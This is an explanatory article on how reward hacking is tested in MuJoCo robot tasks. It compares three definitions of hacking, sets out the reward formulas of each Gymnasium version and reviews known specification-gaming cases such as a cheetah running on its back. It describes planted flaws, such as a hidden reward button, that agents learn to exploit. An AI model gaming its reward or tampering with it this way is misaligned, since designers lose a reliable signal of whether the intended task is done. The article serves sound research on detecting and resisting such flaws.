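# Reward hacking in MuJoCo control tasks: how it is tested and how reinforcement learning methods are compared

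## What does a reward-hacking test in MuJoCo measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Reward hacking occurs when the agent finds a way to collect more reward while doing the intended task worse. Researchers who study reward hacking or test safeguards against it often use simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, because they can train many agents with little compute and write the faulty reward themselves.

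MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics engine that computes how a jointed body moves when motors twist its joints and its feet strike the ground. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, Roboti LLC first developed the engine, and Google DeepMind acquired it and made it free in October 2021, then open-sourced it in May 2022. The engine contains no tasks, so Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's Python library for reinforcement learning, supplies them. Each task has a robot, a starting position, a reward and a rule for when to stop. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks, and five of them recur in work on reward hacking. Hopper is a single leg that should hop forward, Walker2d is a pair of legs that should walk, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner, Ant is a four-legged robot in three dimensions, and Reacher is an arm that should touch a target.

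### The tasks and their reward

In Hopper, the agent receives eleven numbers at every step (the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and various velocities) and outputs three torques, for the thigh, leg and foot joints. The policy is the rule that maps the eleven numbers to the torques, usually a small neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. Each attempt, called an episode, starts with the robot upright and ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds at the default step length in Gymnasium's *Hopper*. The robot counts as fallen if its torso drops to 0.7 metres or lower, or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below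 1.

The walking and running tasks share one general form of reward. Its fullest version appears in Gymnasium's *Ant*:

$$r = w_f \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} + h - w_c \lVert a \rVert^2 - w_k \lVert F \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards forward speed. The second, $h$, is the healthy bonus, a fixed reward for each step in which the robot has not fallen. The third is the control cost, which penalizes large torques $a$, and the last penalizes the contact forces $F$ between the robot and the ground. By default, Ant has $w_f = 1$, $h = 1$, $w_c = 0.5$ and $w_k = 0.0005$. Hopper has the same speed weight and bonus, a control weight of 0.001, and no contact term. HalfCheetah has neither a healthy bonus nor a rule about falling. Reacher's task involves no forward travel, so its reward is instead higher when the fingertip is closer to the target.

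The same "speed minus effort" formula can create quite different incentives depending on its weights. Ant has eight motors with torques between −1 and 1, and full power at every joint subtracts 4 points per step, four times the healthy bonus. In Hopper, the control cost can never exceed 0.003 per step, while the healthy bonus is 1. Users can also change the weights. For people who bring their own robot, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends setting the control cost to zero while prototyping and raising it as needed. The defaults also differ between versions. Version 4 of Ant left out the contact cost unless the user asked for it and gave the healthy bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Version 5 changed both, so two papers that report results "on Ant" may have used slightly different rewards.

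A reward-hacking test needs two rewards. The agent trains on the proxy reward $R$, which may be faulty. The experimenters use the true reward $R^*$, which expresses the intended task, only for evaluation. After training, they run the policy and sum each reward to get a proxy return and a true return for the same behaviour. An ordinary comparison of algorithms records only one return, which is not enough to detect hacking.

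The experimenters decide which reward counts as "true". Often they take the stock Gymnasium reward, add a flaw to it, and treat the stock version as $R^*$. A high true return then means that the robot does well by Gymnasium's formula, not necessarily that a person would say it walks well.

### Three definitions of reward hacking

Researchers agree on the rough idea and differ on what exactly has to happen. One definition concerns a pair of reward functions and involves no training at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the two rewards rank in opposite order:

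$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under reward $i$. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because switching to a plan with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

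Such lucky omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not directly apply to a robot with continuous joint angles, but a modified MuJoCo reward is probably hackable too. Because almost every faulty reward meets the definition of hackable, meeting it shows that hacking *could* occur but is of little help in deciding whether a given agent has done it.

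For that, the definition has to refer to what the agent learned. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, attach the term to a policy update. A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

From here on, "reward hacking" means that the proxy return rises while the true return falls, unless a source uses the term differently. An experimenter can check this directly by comparing both returns at two points on a training curve.

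Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, looks at single moments instead. On this definition hacking occurs when there exists a state $s$ and an action $a$ for which $R(s,a) \gg R^*(s,a)$, meaning that the proxy greatly overpays. The definition sets no threshold for "greatly". (The notation varies as well: Singha writes the proxy as $\hat{R}$, while Skalse and colleagues use plain $\mathcal{R}$ for the true reward and $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ for the proxy.)

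An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a simulated runner has episodes of exactly 1,000 steps and $R^*$ rewards forward speed. The proxy $R$ is identical except for two flaws. A hidden button adds 50 points once per episode, and a badly calibrated sensor adds 0.8 points per step whenever the runner shuffles with its torso low. Only four policies are possible.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Largest overpayment in one step |
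|---|---|---|---|
| Stumble | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Run | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Faster run that hits the button | 2,150 | 2,100 | 50 |
| Shuffle | 2,300 | 1,500 | 0.8 |

When an agent moves from Run to the faster run, both returns rise, so the update is not a hack. The button still satisfies Singha's condition, and did so before any agent touched it, because the condition requires only that such a state and action exist. If the agent then moves to Shuffle, the proxy return rises by 150 and the true return drops by 600. This is hacking by the update definition, although no single step is over-rewarded by a large amount. If the button were removed from the environment, nothing would count as hacking under Singha's definition.

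Under the pairwise definition, whether $R$ and $R^*$ form a hackable pair depends on which policies are on the list. With only the first three, $R$ and $R^*$ give the same ranking, so the pair is unhackable. Adding Shuffle makes it hackable, even if the agent never gets beyond Run.

The update definition also has a limitation. An agent that goes straight from Stumble to Shuffle improves on both counts, from 500 to 2,300 and from 500 to 1,500. The definition doesn't count this as hacking, even though the agent ends with the same policy as the one that hacked. Any judgment about hacking therefore depends on what the experimenters compare the final policy with.

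Singha also proposes a graded measure, the average absolute difference between proxy and true reward over the steps a policy actually visits. It works better on the examples in the table, giving 0.05 per step for the button and 0.8 for Shuffle. But it also counts differences that don't affect how policies rank. A proxy that adds 10 points to the true reward on every step of these fixed-length episodes has an average gap of 10, yet the ranking stays the same. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode early, the same 10 points would act as a very large healthy bonus and could change what the agent learns.

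### The algorithms that do the learning

These tests repeatedly use four standard algorithms, either as the learner within a safeguard or as the baseline the safeguard is compared with. The algorithms differ in the data they learn from and in what limits their updates.

TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is on-policy, which means that it learns only from data gathered by the current policy. After each batch it estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$ of every action taken, that is, how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes advantageous actions more likely, within a limit:

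$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,\hat{A}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The limit comes from a theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). The paper proves that the return cannot fall from one update to the next if the algorithm subtracts a penalty of $C$ times the largest divergence in any state, where $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and the penalty would permit only tiny steps. The practical algorithm therefore caps the average divergence instead, so the return tends to improve but is no longer guaranteed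 to. The paper calls this return the "true objective", which can mislead here because it means the expected return under whatever reward the agent trains on. If that reward is faulty, the theorem guarantees only that the *proxy* return will not fall.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is also on-policy and aims for the same stability with a simpler method. It runs several passes of gradient ascent over each batch and clips the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that raising the probability of a good action beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares PPO with and without clipping on seven MuJoCo tasks, with three seeds each (a seed fixes the randomness of one training run). On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores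 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The second average was negative because that version did worse than a random policy on HalfCheetah. Both scores were calculated from the training reward, the only reward in the experiment.

SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy. It stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and keeps learning from old ones, so it can usually learn from less data. It uses the buffer to train two networks, called critics, to predict the return that follows each action, and takes the lower of the two predictions to guard against overestimates. Its objective adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, the randomness of the policy, so that the agent continues to vary its actions. SAC has no equivalent of TRPO's cap or PPO's clipping to keep the new policy close to the previous one.

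TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is also off-policy, with a replay buffer and paired critics. Its policy is deterministic, so it explores by adding noise to its actions. It updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little clipped noise to the actions used in the critics' targets, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a narrow error in a predicted value. These measures guard against errors in the agent's own estimates. But if the environment actually gives 50 points for a button, an accurate critic will learn to predict 50 points, and the buffer can feed that one transition into many later updates.

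### What makes a method safety-oriented

None of the four has a mechanism for treating $R$ as possibly wrong. Safety-oriented methods add such a mechanism or another source of information about what the designers want. They fall roughly into three kinds.

Some methods treat the reward itself as unreliable. Singha's method divides the estimated value of an action by one plus a weighted sum of two uncertainties, the disagreement among several value networks and the disagreement among simulated human annotators. An action with a value of 10 and a weighted uncertainty of 1 counts as 5. The method explicitly assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest. A consistent flaw would break it, since the networks and annotators can all agree about a button that gives reward every time. Opryshko and colleagues screen transitions. Before a suspicious transition enters the replay buffer,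 their method forecasts the result of briefly training with and without it, scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the transition if including it lowers the score. This requires a starting set of transitions free of hacking. Other methods in this group define an uncertainty set, a collection of rewards that might be the true one, and maximise the return under the worst of them.

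A different approach keeps the agent close to a trusted policy, though a limit tight enough to block the hack may also block real improvement. This approach is easy to confuse with TRPO because both may measure distance with the same KL divergence. But TRPO measures distance from the policy before the latest update, so the reference changes with each update. After several hundred small updates, the policy can be far from where it started and can be exploiting the reward.

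Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the reward while keeping a separately measured cost below a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) does this with trust-region updates and derives a bound on how much performance a single update can lose. For a walking robot, the cost might count the steps in which a joint moves dangerously fast. As Singha points out, an agent can respect every such limit and still hack the reward. A well-chosen cost may happen to rule out the hack, but then the experimenters have given the agent part of the information in $R^*$. Plain SAC and PPO never receive that information, so a comparison with them is hard to call fair.

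There is no standard suite for comparing these methods. The best-known collection of misspecified rewards, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), has nine proxies across traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid, but no MuJoCo task. The named reward-hacking benchmarks current in 2026 test language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models as agents with a command line and a file system, and lists ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, both built on programming tasks, as the most closely related benchmarks. In MuJoCo, Opryshko and colleagues modified Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah so that other researchers could study hacking in continuous control, but they state that their evaluation covers diverse hacking mechanisms "rather than providing a controlled benchmark". Singha's experiments use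 Hopper and Walker2d, in an older version of the environments and with a different definition of hacking, so percentages from the two papers can't be compared.

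## How can the standard tasks be exploited with their rewards unchanged?

If the experimenters use the stock reward as the true reward, an agent in an unmodified task cannot hack it under the update definition, because $R$ and $R^*$ are the same function and one return cannot rise while the other falls. But the agent can still collect the stock reward in ways the task's designers did not intend. The broader term for this is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (*Specification gaming*, 2020) define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The descriptions of these tasks give the intended outcome in only a sentence or two, for example that the hopper should make hops that carry it forward.

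Such solutions matter for reward-hacking tests because they exist before anyone adds a flaw. If researchers plant a bug in Hopper and the robot stops hopping, they have to rule out that the standard reward already encouraged standing still.

### What each task rewards

The table covers the current version of each task, version 5, with default settings. It adds Humanoid, a two-legged robot with arms and 17 motors, to the five tasks already introduced. $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $a$ the torques, $F$ the contact forces, and $d$ the distance from Reacher's fingertip to the target. The Hopper and Ant rows come from Gymnasium, and the others from the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Humanoid* and *Reacher* pages.

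| Task (v5) | Reward per step | The episode ends early if | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $v + 1 - 0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | the torso is at 0.7 m or lower, or tilts by 0.2 rad or more | 1,000 steps (8 s) |
| Walker2d | $v + 1 - 0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | the torso leaves the range 0.8–2.0 m, or tilts by more than 1 rad | 1,000 steps (8 s) |
| HalfCheetah | $v - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$ | never | 1,000 steps (50 s) |
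| Ant | $v + 1 - 0.5\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.0005\lVert F\rVert^2$ | the torso leaves the range 0.2–1.0 m | 1,000 steps (50 s) |
| Humanoid | $1.25v + 5 - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.0000005\lVert F\rVert^2$ | the torso leaves the range 1.0–2.0 m | 1,000 steps (15 s) |
| Reacher | $-d - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$ | never | 50 steps (1 s) |

(Hopper, Walker2d and Ant also stop if the simulation produces absurd values, such as an infinite velocity.)

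None of the reward formulas has a term for posture or gait. The speed term tracks a single point, such as the torso in Hopper or the centre of mass in Humanoid, so any motion that moves that point forward at the same speed earns the same speed reward. Only the rules for ending an episode favour a normal posture, and they vary a lot between tasks. The episode ends if the hopper leans more than about 11 degrees or the walker more than about 57, but the cheetah can lie upside down for all 50 seconds.

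The size of the healthy bonus relative to the reward for speed also varies by task. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, staying up earns as much as moving at 1 metre per second. In Humanoid, it earns as much as moving at 4 metres per second, a running speed. A humanoid that stands for the whole episode collects about 5,000 points, and one that walks at 1 metre per second collects about 6,250, so a humanoid with a reported return of 5,000 may not be walking at all.

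### A hopper that only stands

A hopper that learns to balance in place earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and the control cost takes away at most 3 points in all, so its return is about 1,000. This is higher than the return of a hopper that moves at a steady 2 metres per second and falls after 300 steps, which earns 3 points per step, or about 900 in all.

The learning algorithm usually maximises the discounted return, which changes the comparison. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value, so the eventual fall hardly matters at the start of the episode.

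| Behaviour | Distance | Return | Discounted return ($\gamma = 0.99$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for 1,000 steps | 0 m | 1,000 | 100 |
| Moves at 2 m/s, falls after 300 steps | 4.8 m | 900 | 285 |
| Moves at 2 m/s for 1,000 steps | 16 m | 3,000 | 300 |

These figures are calculated from the reward formula, not measured from trained agents, and they ignore the control cost and the time needed to get up to speed. They show that standing still is far from the best solution by either measure. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper, which requires an average speed of 2.8 metres per second over a full episode.

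An agent can still get stuck standing in place early in training. A hopper moving at 2 metres per second has to stay up for 41 steps, a third of a second, to get a higher discounted return than it would by standing. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs 110 steps. Most early attempts at hopping end sooner than that, so an agent that has learned to balance loses reward when it tries to hop, and has to go through a period of lower returns before hopping earns more reward than standing.

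Whether switching to standing counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of $R^*$. If the true reward is distance travelled, going from the second row of the table to the first raises the proxy return from 900 to 1,000 and lowers the true return from 4.8 metres to 0, which fits the update definition. But the discounted return falls from 285 to 100, so optimising well at $\gamma = 0.99$ would not favour the switch. Researchers usually report the undiscounted return, and a rise in that return alongside a drop in distance doesn't by itself prove that the agent was optimising for the healthy bonus.

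### Why a constant bonus matters only where an episode can end early

The healthy bonus is a constant, and the effect of a constant depends on whether the agent controls the length of the episode. Let $T$ be the number of steps before the episode ends. Adding $c$ points to every step changes the expected return of a policy from $J(\pi)$ to

$$J_c(\pi) = J(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

In HalfCheetah, the episode length $T$ is 1,000 whatever the robot does, so every policy gains the same $1{,}000c$ points and the ranking doesn't change. In Hopper, $T$ is small for a policy that falls and 1,000 for one that doesn't, so the extra term rewards staying up. Discounting replaces $T$ with $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, but the same argument holds.

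A learning algorithm also has to treat the two kinds of ending differently. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* separates termination, where the agent reaches a final state whose value is 0, from truncation, where something outside the task, typically a time limit, cuts the episode short. A fall in Hopper or Humanoid is a termination, so the agent loses all later bonuses, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ total up to 100 discounted points in Hopper and 500 in Humanoid. HalfCheetah's limit of 1,000 steps is a truncation, so a correctly written algorithm still estimates the reward that would have followed, including the constant. A very large constant might slow learning, because the critics have to fit the offset, but it doesn't favor one gait over another.

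A negative constant reverses the incentive, so the agent benefits from ending the episode quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay by a researcher then working on robot learning, describes an agent that a colleague of Irpan's trained to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative reward was plentiful and positive reward was hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once. Irpan heard the story second-hand, and it doesn't involve one of the standard tasks.

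Ant's weights can produce the same incentive early in training, though. An untrained ant that draws its torques uniformly between −1 and 1 incurs an average control cost of 1.33 per step, more than its healthy bonus of 1. Until it moves forward, it loses about a third of a point per step, so a shorter episode gives a higher return. It can also raise its return by using smaller torques, and this helps more than ending the episode sooner, because an ant that stays up with its motors off receives the full bonus. A return near 1,000 may therefore mean that Ant, too, has learned to keep still.

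### The cheetah on its back

The best-known odd behaviour in an unmodified task is that of a HalfCheetah that travels forward on its back, which Irpan shows in a video. It was trained with the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm. Irpan's best guess is that the agent found through random exploration that falling forward earned a little more than standing still, so it learned to fall forward every time. In this account, it then found that one large burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward. Once it was flipping reliably, learning to push itself along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run.

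Each of these steps is possible because the reward rises smoothly with speed. This kind of reward, called a shaped reward, gives partial credit for partial progress, which helps an agent get started but can also lead it into a dead end. HalfCheetah has no stopping rule, so the robot can keep practising on its back. In Walker2d, the episode would end when the robot tilted past 1 radian, before it could practise anything in that position.

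Irpan describes the cheetah as stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse although a very different policy would do better. He does not call this reward hacking, a term he keeps for solutions that earn *more* than the one the designer intended, which he considers the exception. He also attributes a failed Reacher run to a local optimum. In that run, the network's initial random weights produced torques near the maximum in one direction or the other, the arm began to spin, and the agent never took enough corrective steps in a row to discover that it could stop. The spinning did not exploit the reward, because full torque at both joints reduces the reward by 0.2 points per step, or 10 points over an episode, and an arm that does nothing avoids this penalty.

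This distinction matters when comparing algorithms. Better exploration or optimisation should get a robot out of a local optimum, because the stock reward is already higher for running than for sliding. With a true hack, better optimisation makes things worse, because the reward is higher for the unintended behaviour. So if algorithm A leaves the cheetah on its back and algorithm B gets it running, B is the better optimiser, but it isn't necessarily better at resisting a faulty reward and might well find the fault faster.

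The video also reflects the algorithms of its time. The Farama Foundation writes in its announcement of version 5 that TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex MuJoCo tasks. Runs can still fail, but a cheetah on its back is now more likely to come from an unlucky random seed than to be the typical result.

Irpan's essay includes several other stories often repeated as examples of reward hacking. In one, a simulated arm that should reach a point above a table slams the table until the point moves to the arm. In another, a robot hand throws a hammer at a nail. He says he heard these two from other researchers and saw no videos. His block-stacking example comes from a paper by Popov and colleagues (2017), in which the reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face and the robot learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. All of these examples involve custom rewards that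 their designers got wrong. The essay's only examples from the standard tasks are the cheetah and the spinning arm, and by Irpan's account neither is a hack.

### Gaits that depend on contact physics

A robot can also move in a way that works in the simulator but would be useless or destructive in a real machine, and the reward does little to discourage this. Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have no contact cost, so there is no direct penalty for striking the ground hard. Ant has one, but Gymnasium clips each of the 78 force values to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, which caps the cost at 0.039 points per step. An ant that reached the cap on every step would lose only 39 points in an episode, against a listed reward threshold of 6,000.

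In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so the right foot slid more easily. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, and the Farama Foundation notes that the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move. A policy trained on an older version could have developed a limp or a drag step that suited the slippery foot, and the reward would have measured only its speed. This is an inference from the model file, not a reported observation.

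*Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated humanoid from earlier DeepMind work that flails its arms as it runs, and calls the motion "a probable local optimum". It adds that PPO produced similarly unintuitive movement in a different robot, Robosimian. Gymnasium's humanoid is a different model, but its reward weights would penalise flailing only slightly. Its arms have six motors with torques of at most 0.4, and running all of them at full power lowers the reward by less than 0.1 points per step. Flailing makes up for that penalty if it adds 8 centimetres per second to the robot's speed. Flailing that prevents a fall gains much more, since each further step is worth 5 points.

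Whether any of this counts as exploitation is partly subjective, because the standard tasks never required a natural gait. The Farama Foundation writes that the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic compared with actual robots.

### How the reference reward changed between versions

The task rewards were not quite fixed, but most of these papers name a task and its version, such as "Ant-v2" or "Hopper-v4", and treat its reward as fixed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 5 came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024. Versions 2 and 3 depend on mujoco-py, an older, unmaintained Python interface to the physics engine, and moved to a separate package in June 2025. The notes up to April 2026 list no version 6.

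Version 5's changes to the healthy bonus and contact cost in Ant's reward also applied to other tasks. Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid had the same healthy bonus error as Ant. With default settings the episode ends on the first unhealthy step, so the error added at most one bonus per episode, which is 5 points in Humanoid and 1 point in the other three. That is negligible for a trained robot with a return in the thousands, but it is a few per cent of the return for a robot early in training whose episodes last twenty steps, and the robot receives it at the moment of falling. The Farama Foundation reports that the fix led to faster learning.

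Versions 2 and 3 of Ant and Humanoid included the contact cost, but users reported that the contact forces, and so the cost, were always zero with mujoco-py versions newer than 2.0. Two laboratories running Ant-v2 could therefore train on different rewards if they had installed different versions of mujoco-py. In version 4, Ant left the cost out by default, and a bug kept it at zero in Humanoid. Version 5 restored Humanoid's cost with the same defaults as version 3.

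Version 5 changed the timing of Reacher's distance reward but not the reward weights. Earlier versions used the arm's position before the physics step, so each action earned a reward for where the fingertip had been 0.02 seconds earlier. The Farama Foundation lists no change to HalfCheetah's reward in version 5, so HalfCheetah is the easiest of the six tasks to compare across older and newer papers.

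Most of these differences have a small effect on the score, and changes outside the reward may matter as much. Version 5 of Ant gives the agent 105 numbers by default, including 78 contact forces that version 4 left out unless the user enabled them. Release 0.21 of Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium, slightly changed the robot model within versions 2 and 3 of Humanoid, and the documentation warns that training results from before and after the change are not comparable. If a method is tested on a newer version of a task and compared with baseline numbers copied from an older one, it may look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the method.

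### Do results on one Hopper carry over to another?

Changing versions matters much less than changing suites. Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite both run on MuJoCo, and each has a Hopper environment in which a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling over. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether algorithms that do well on one also do well on the other. The DeepMind version has an extra link and joint in the torso. Its reward at each step is always between 0 and 1, so a perfect episode of 1,000 steps scores 1,000. Episodes never end early, so a robot that falls stays on the ground, earning nothing, until time runs out.

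The experiment compared three algorithms: SAC, MBPO (model-based policy optimization) and ALM (aligned latent models). MBPO and ALM are model-based, meaning that they learn to predict how the environment responds and use the predictions in training. Both also use SAC internally. All three algorithms were first published with results on the Gym version. Voelcker and colleagues ran each one on the standard Gym Hopper, the same task without early termination, and the DeepMind Hopper. They used 30 seeds, a large number for this field, and kept each algorithm's published settings across all variants.

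On the standard Gym Hopper, the two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind Hopper, they earned no reward, and some moderate tuning did not fix this. SAC learned something there but did poorly. Whether a reader would choose SAC or a model-based method therefore depends on which Hopper result they saw.

The middle variant tested the obvious explanation, early termination. Without termination, MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM reached returns similar to those they reached with it. Its absence may therefore explain part of MBPO's failure, but it can't explain ALM's. The remaining differences between the two suites, in the body and the reward, change together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Voelcker and colleagues point out that another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, performs strongly on the DeepMind Hopper, so model-based learning as such isn't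 the cause.

This short workshop paper covers one robot and uses existing implementations with largely fixed settings, so it does not show that rankings fail to transfer in general. But it is a reason for caution about tests of reward hacking, where researchers alter the reward itself. If the order of three algorithms can reverse between two versions of Hopper that both reward hopping, a safeguard that beats SAC on one altered Hopper may not beat it on another.

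Voelcker and colleagues also ran DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), an algorithm that uses no task reward and trains a set of skills to be as distinguishable from one another as possible. The original work had reported a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym Hopper. On the DeepMind Hopper, nearly all the skills they show settle into different fixed poses within 50 to 100 steps. When falling over has no consequence, holding distinct poses is the easiest way for skills to be distinguishable. On the Gym version, collapsing into a pose ends the episode, so the stopping rule had been encouraging movement without any reward term.

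## Which tasks have been altered so that proxy and true reward separate?

When the stock reward serves as both $R$ and $R^*$, the two are identical, so researchers who want to observe reward hacking in these tasks have to make them differ. Some add a false bonus to the stock reward. Others drop one of its terms or give a term the wrong weight. A third approach trains the agent on a reward that a neural network has learned from preferences between short clips of behaviour, and the network's errors make $R$ differ from $R^*$. These flaws vary greatly in size and in how early the agent encounters them, and a safeguard that catches one may miss another.

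### False bonuses

Opryshko and colleagues kept the standard rewards of Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah (all version 5) and added a bonus that the agent receives only under particular conditions. The true return is the return without the bonus.

In Reacher, a small region of the workspace acts as a hidden button. If the arm's fingertip stays inside it for 15 steps in a row, the agent receives a one-time bonus of 50 points. This represents a robot tampering with its own reward by holding down a button. Fifteen steps last 0.3 seconds, almost a third of the episode, and an arm moving at random hardly ever stays in one place that long. TD3 still finds the button because the region is fixed while the target's position changes between episodes. The target eventually lands inside the region, and an agent doing the task properly holds its fingertip there.

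The Ant bonus imitates an overloaded motion sensor. A legged robot that stamps hard enough saturates its accelerometers, the speed reading rises too high, and the reward for speed rises with it. With $F$ for the total contact force and $v$ for forward speed, the proxy is

$$R = R^* + 10F \quad \text{on steps where } F > 400 \text{ and } v > 3.5$$

(The threshold must refer to the raw forces. The 78 clipped values in the stock contact cost have a norm of at most 8.8.)

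HalfCheetah's bonus imitates a downward-facing optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from the movement of the ground's image and overestimates it when the sensor gets too close to the ground. With $z$ for the height coordinate of the robot's front tip in metres, the agent receives 1 point for each millimetre below zero:

$$R = R^* + 1000\,|z| \quad \text{on steps where } z < -0.23 \text{ and } v > 6$$

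All three bonuses are much larger than ordinary reward. An ant moving at 3.5 metres per second earns at most 4.5 points per step, while the smallest possible bonus is 4,000, almost 900 times as much. Two steps with the bonus exceed Gymnasium's reward threshold of 6,000 points for a whole episode. The stock contact cost is far too small to offset the bonus. In HalfCheetah, the smallest bonus is 230 points per step, compared with about 6 for running at the required speed, so 27 steps with the bonus are worth more than a full episode without it.

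*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports results on an older version of Reacher. Arms trained on the true reward averaged −5.56 points per episode, and arms that spun uselessly averaged −42.7. The button is worth more than this difference of about 37 points.

The sensor-based explanations account better for when each bonus is given than for how large it is. Forward speed has a weight of 1 in both running tasks, so a bonus of 4,000 corresponds to a speed reading 4,000 metres per second too high, which a simple plausibility check on the sensor would reject.

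Large, rare bonuses therefore test whether the agent discovers the flaw and whether the safeguard rejects an experience that looks nothing like earlier ones. They are a poor test of how the safeguard handles small flaws. To save computing time, the screening method of Opryshko and colleagues examines a transition only if its reward differs from the learned reward model's prediction by a minimum amount, which is 2 points in Ant and HalfCheetah. A bonus of 4,000 far exceeds that minimum, but a transition with a sensor error of 0.8 points per step, like the one that led the invented runner to shuffle, would enter the replay buffer unexamined.

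Lowering the minimum to zero would not help if the flaw adds reward from the first step. The method learns what normal reward looks like from a starting set of random motion, which is clean only because random motion almost never triggers the three bonuses. If every shuffling step in that set had received a little extra reward, the reward model would have learned the extra as part of the task. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing the racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the track. Their control experiment also suggests that a simple method can reject conspicuous flaws. In all three MuJoCo tasks, training on a reward model that was fitted to the random motion and then frozen, without any screening, matched training on the true reward.

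A cheetah can collect its bonus only while it runs faster than 6 metres per second, and running fast also earns true reward, so finding the flaw doesn't automatically lower the true return. In Ant, however, TD3 ended with a lower true return when it trained with the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing high contact forces is brittle and does not lead to stable policies. If they are right, part of the loss comes from failed learning rather than a successful exploit.

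### Dropped and misweighted terms

A proxy that omits a penalty is flawed from the first step, and the omission never produces a surprising reward. Pan and colleagues use the term misweighting for proxies that contain the right terms in the wrong proportions, and a missing penalty is the extreme case, with a weight of zero. They distinguish misweighting from ontological errors, where the proxy measures a different quantity from the one that matters, and scope errors, where it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

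In the MuJoCo tasks the control cost is the obvious term to drop, but the effect depends on the robot. These figures follow from the version 5 rewards:

| Task | Most that the control cost can remove in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 points |
| HalfCheetah | 600 points |
| Ant | 4,000 points |

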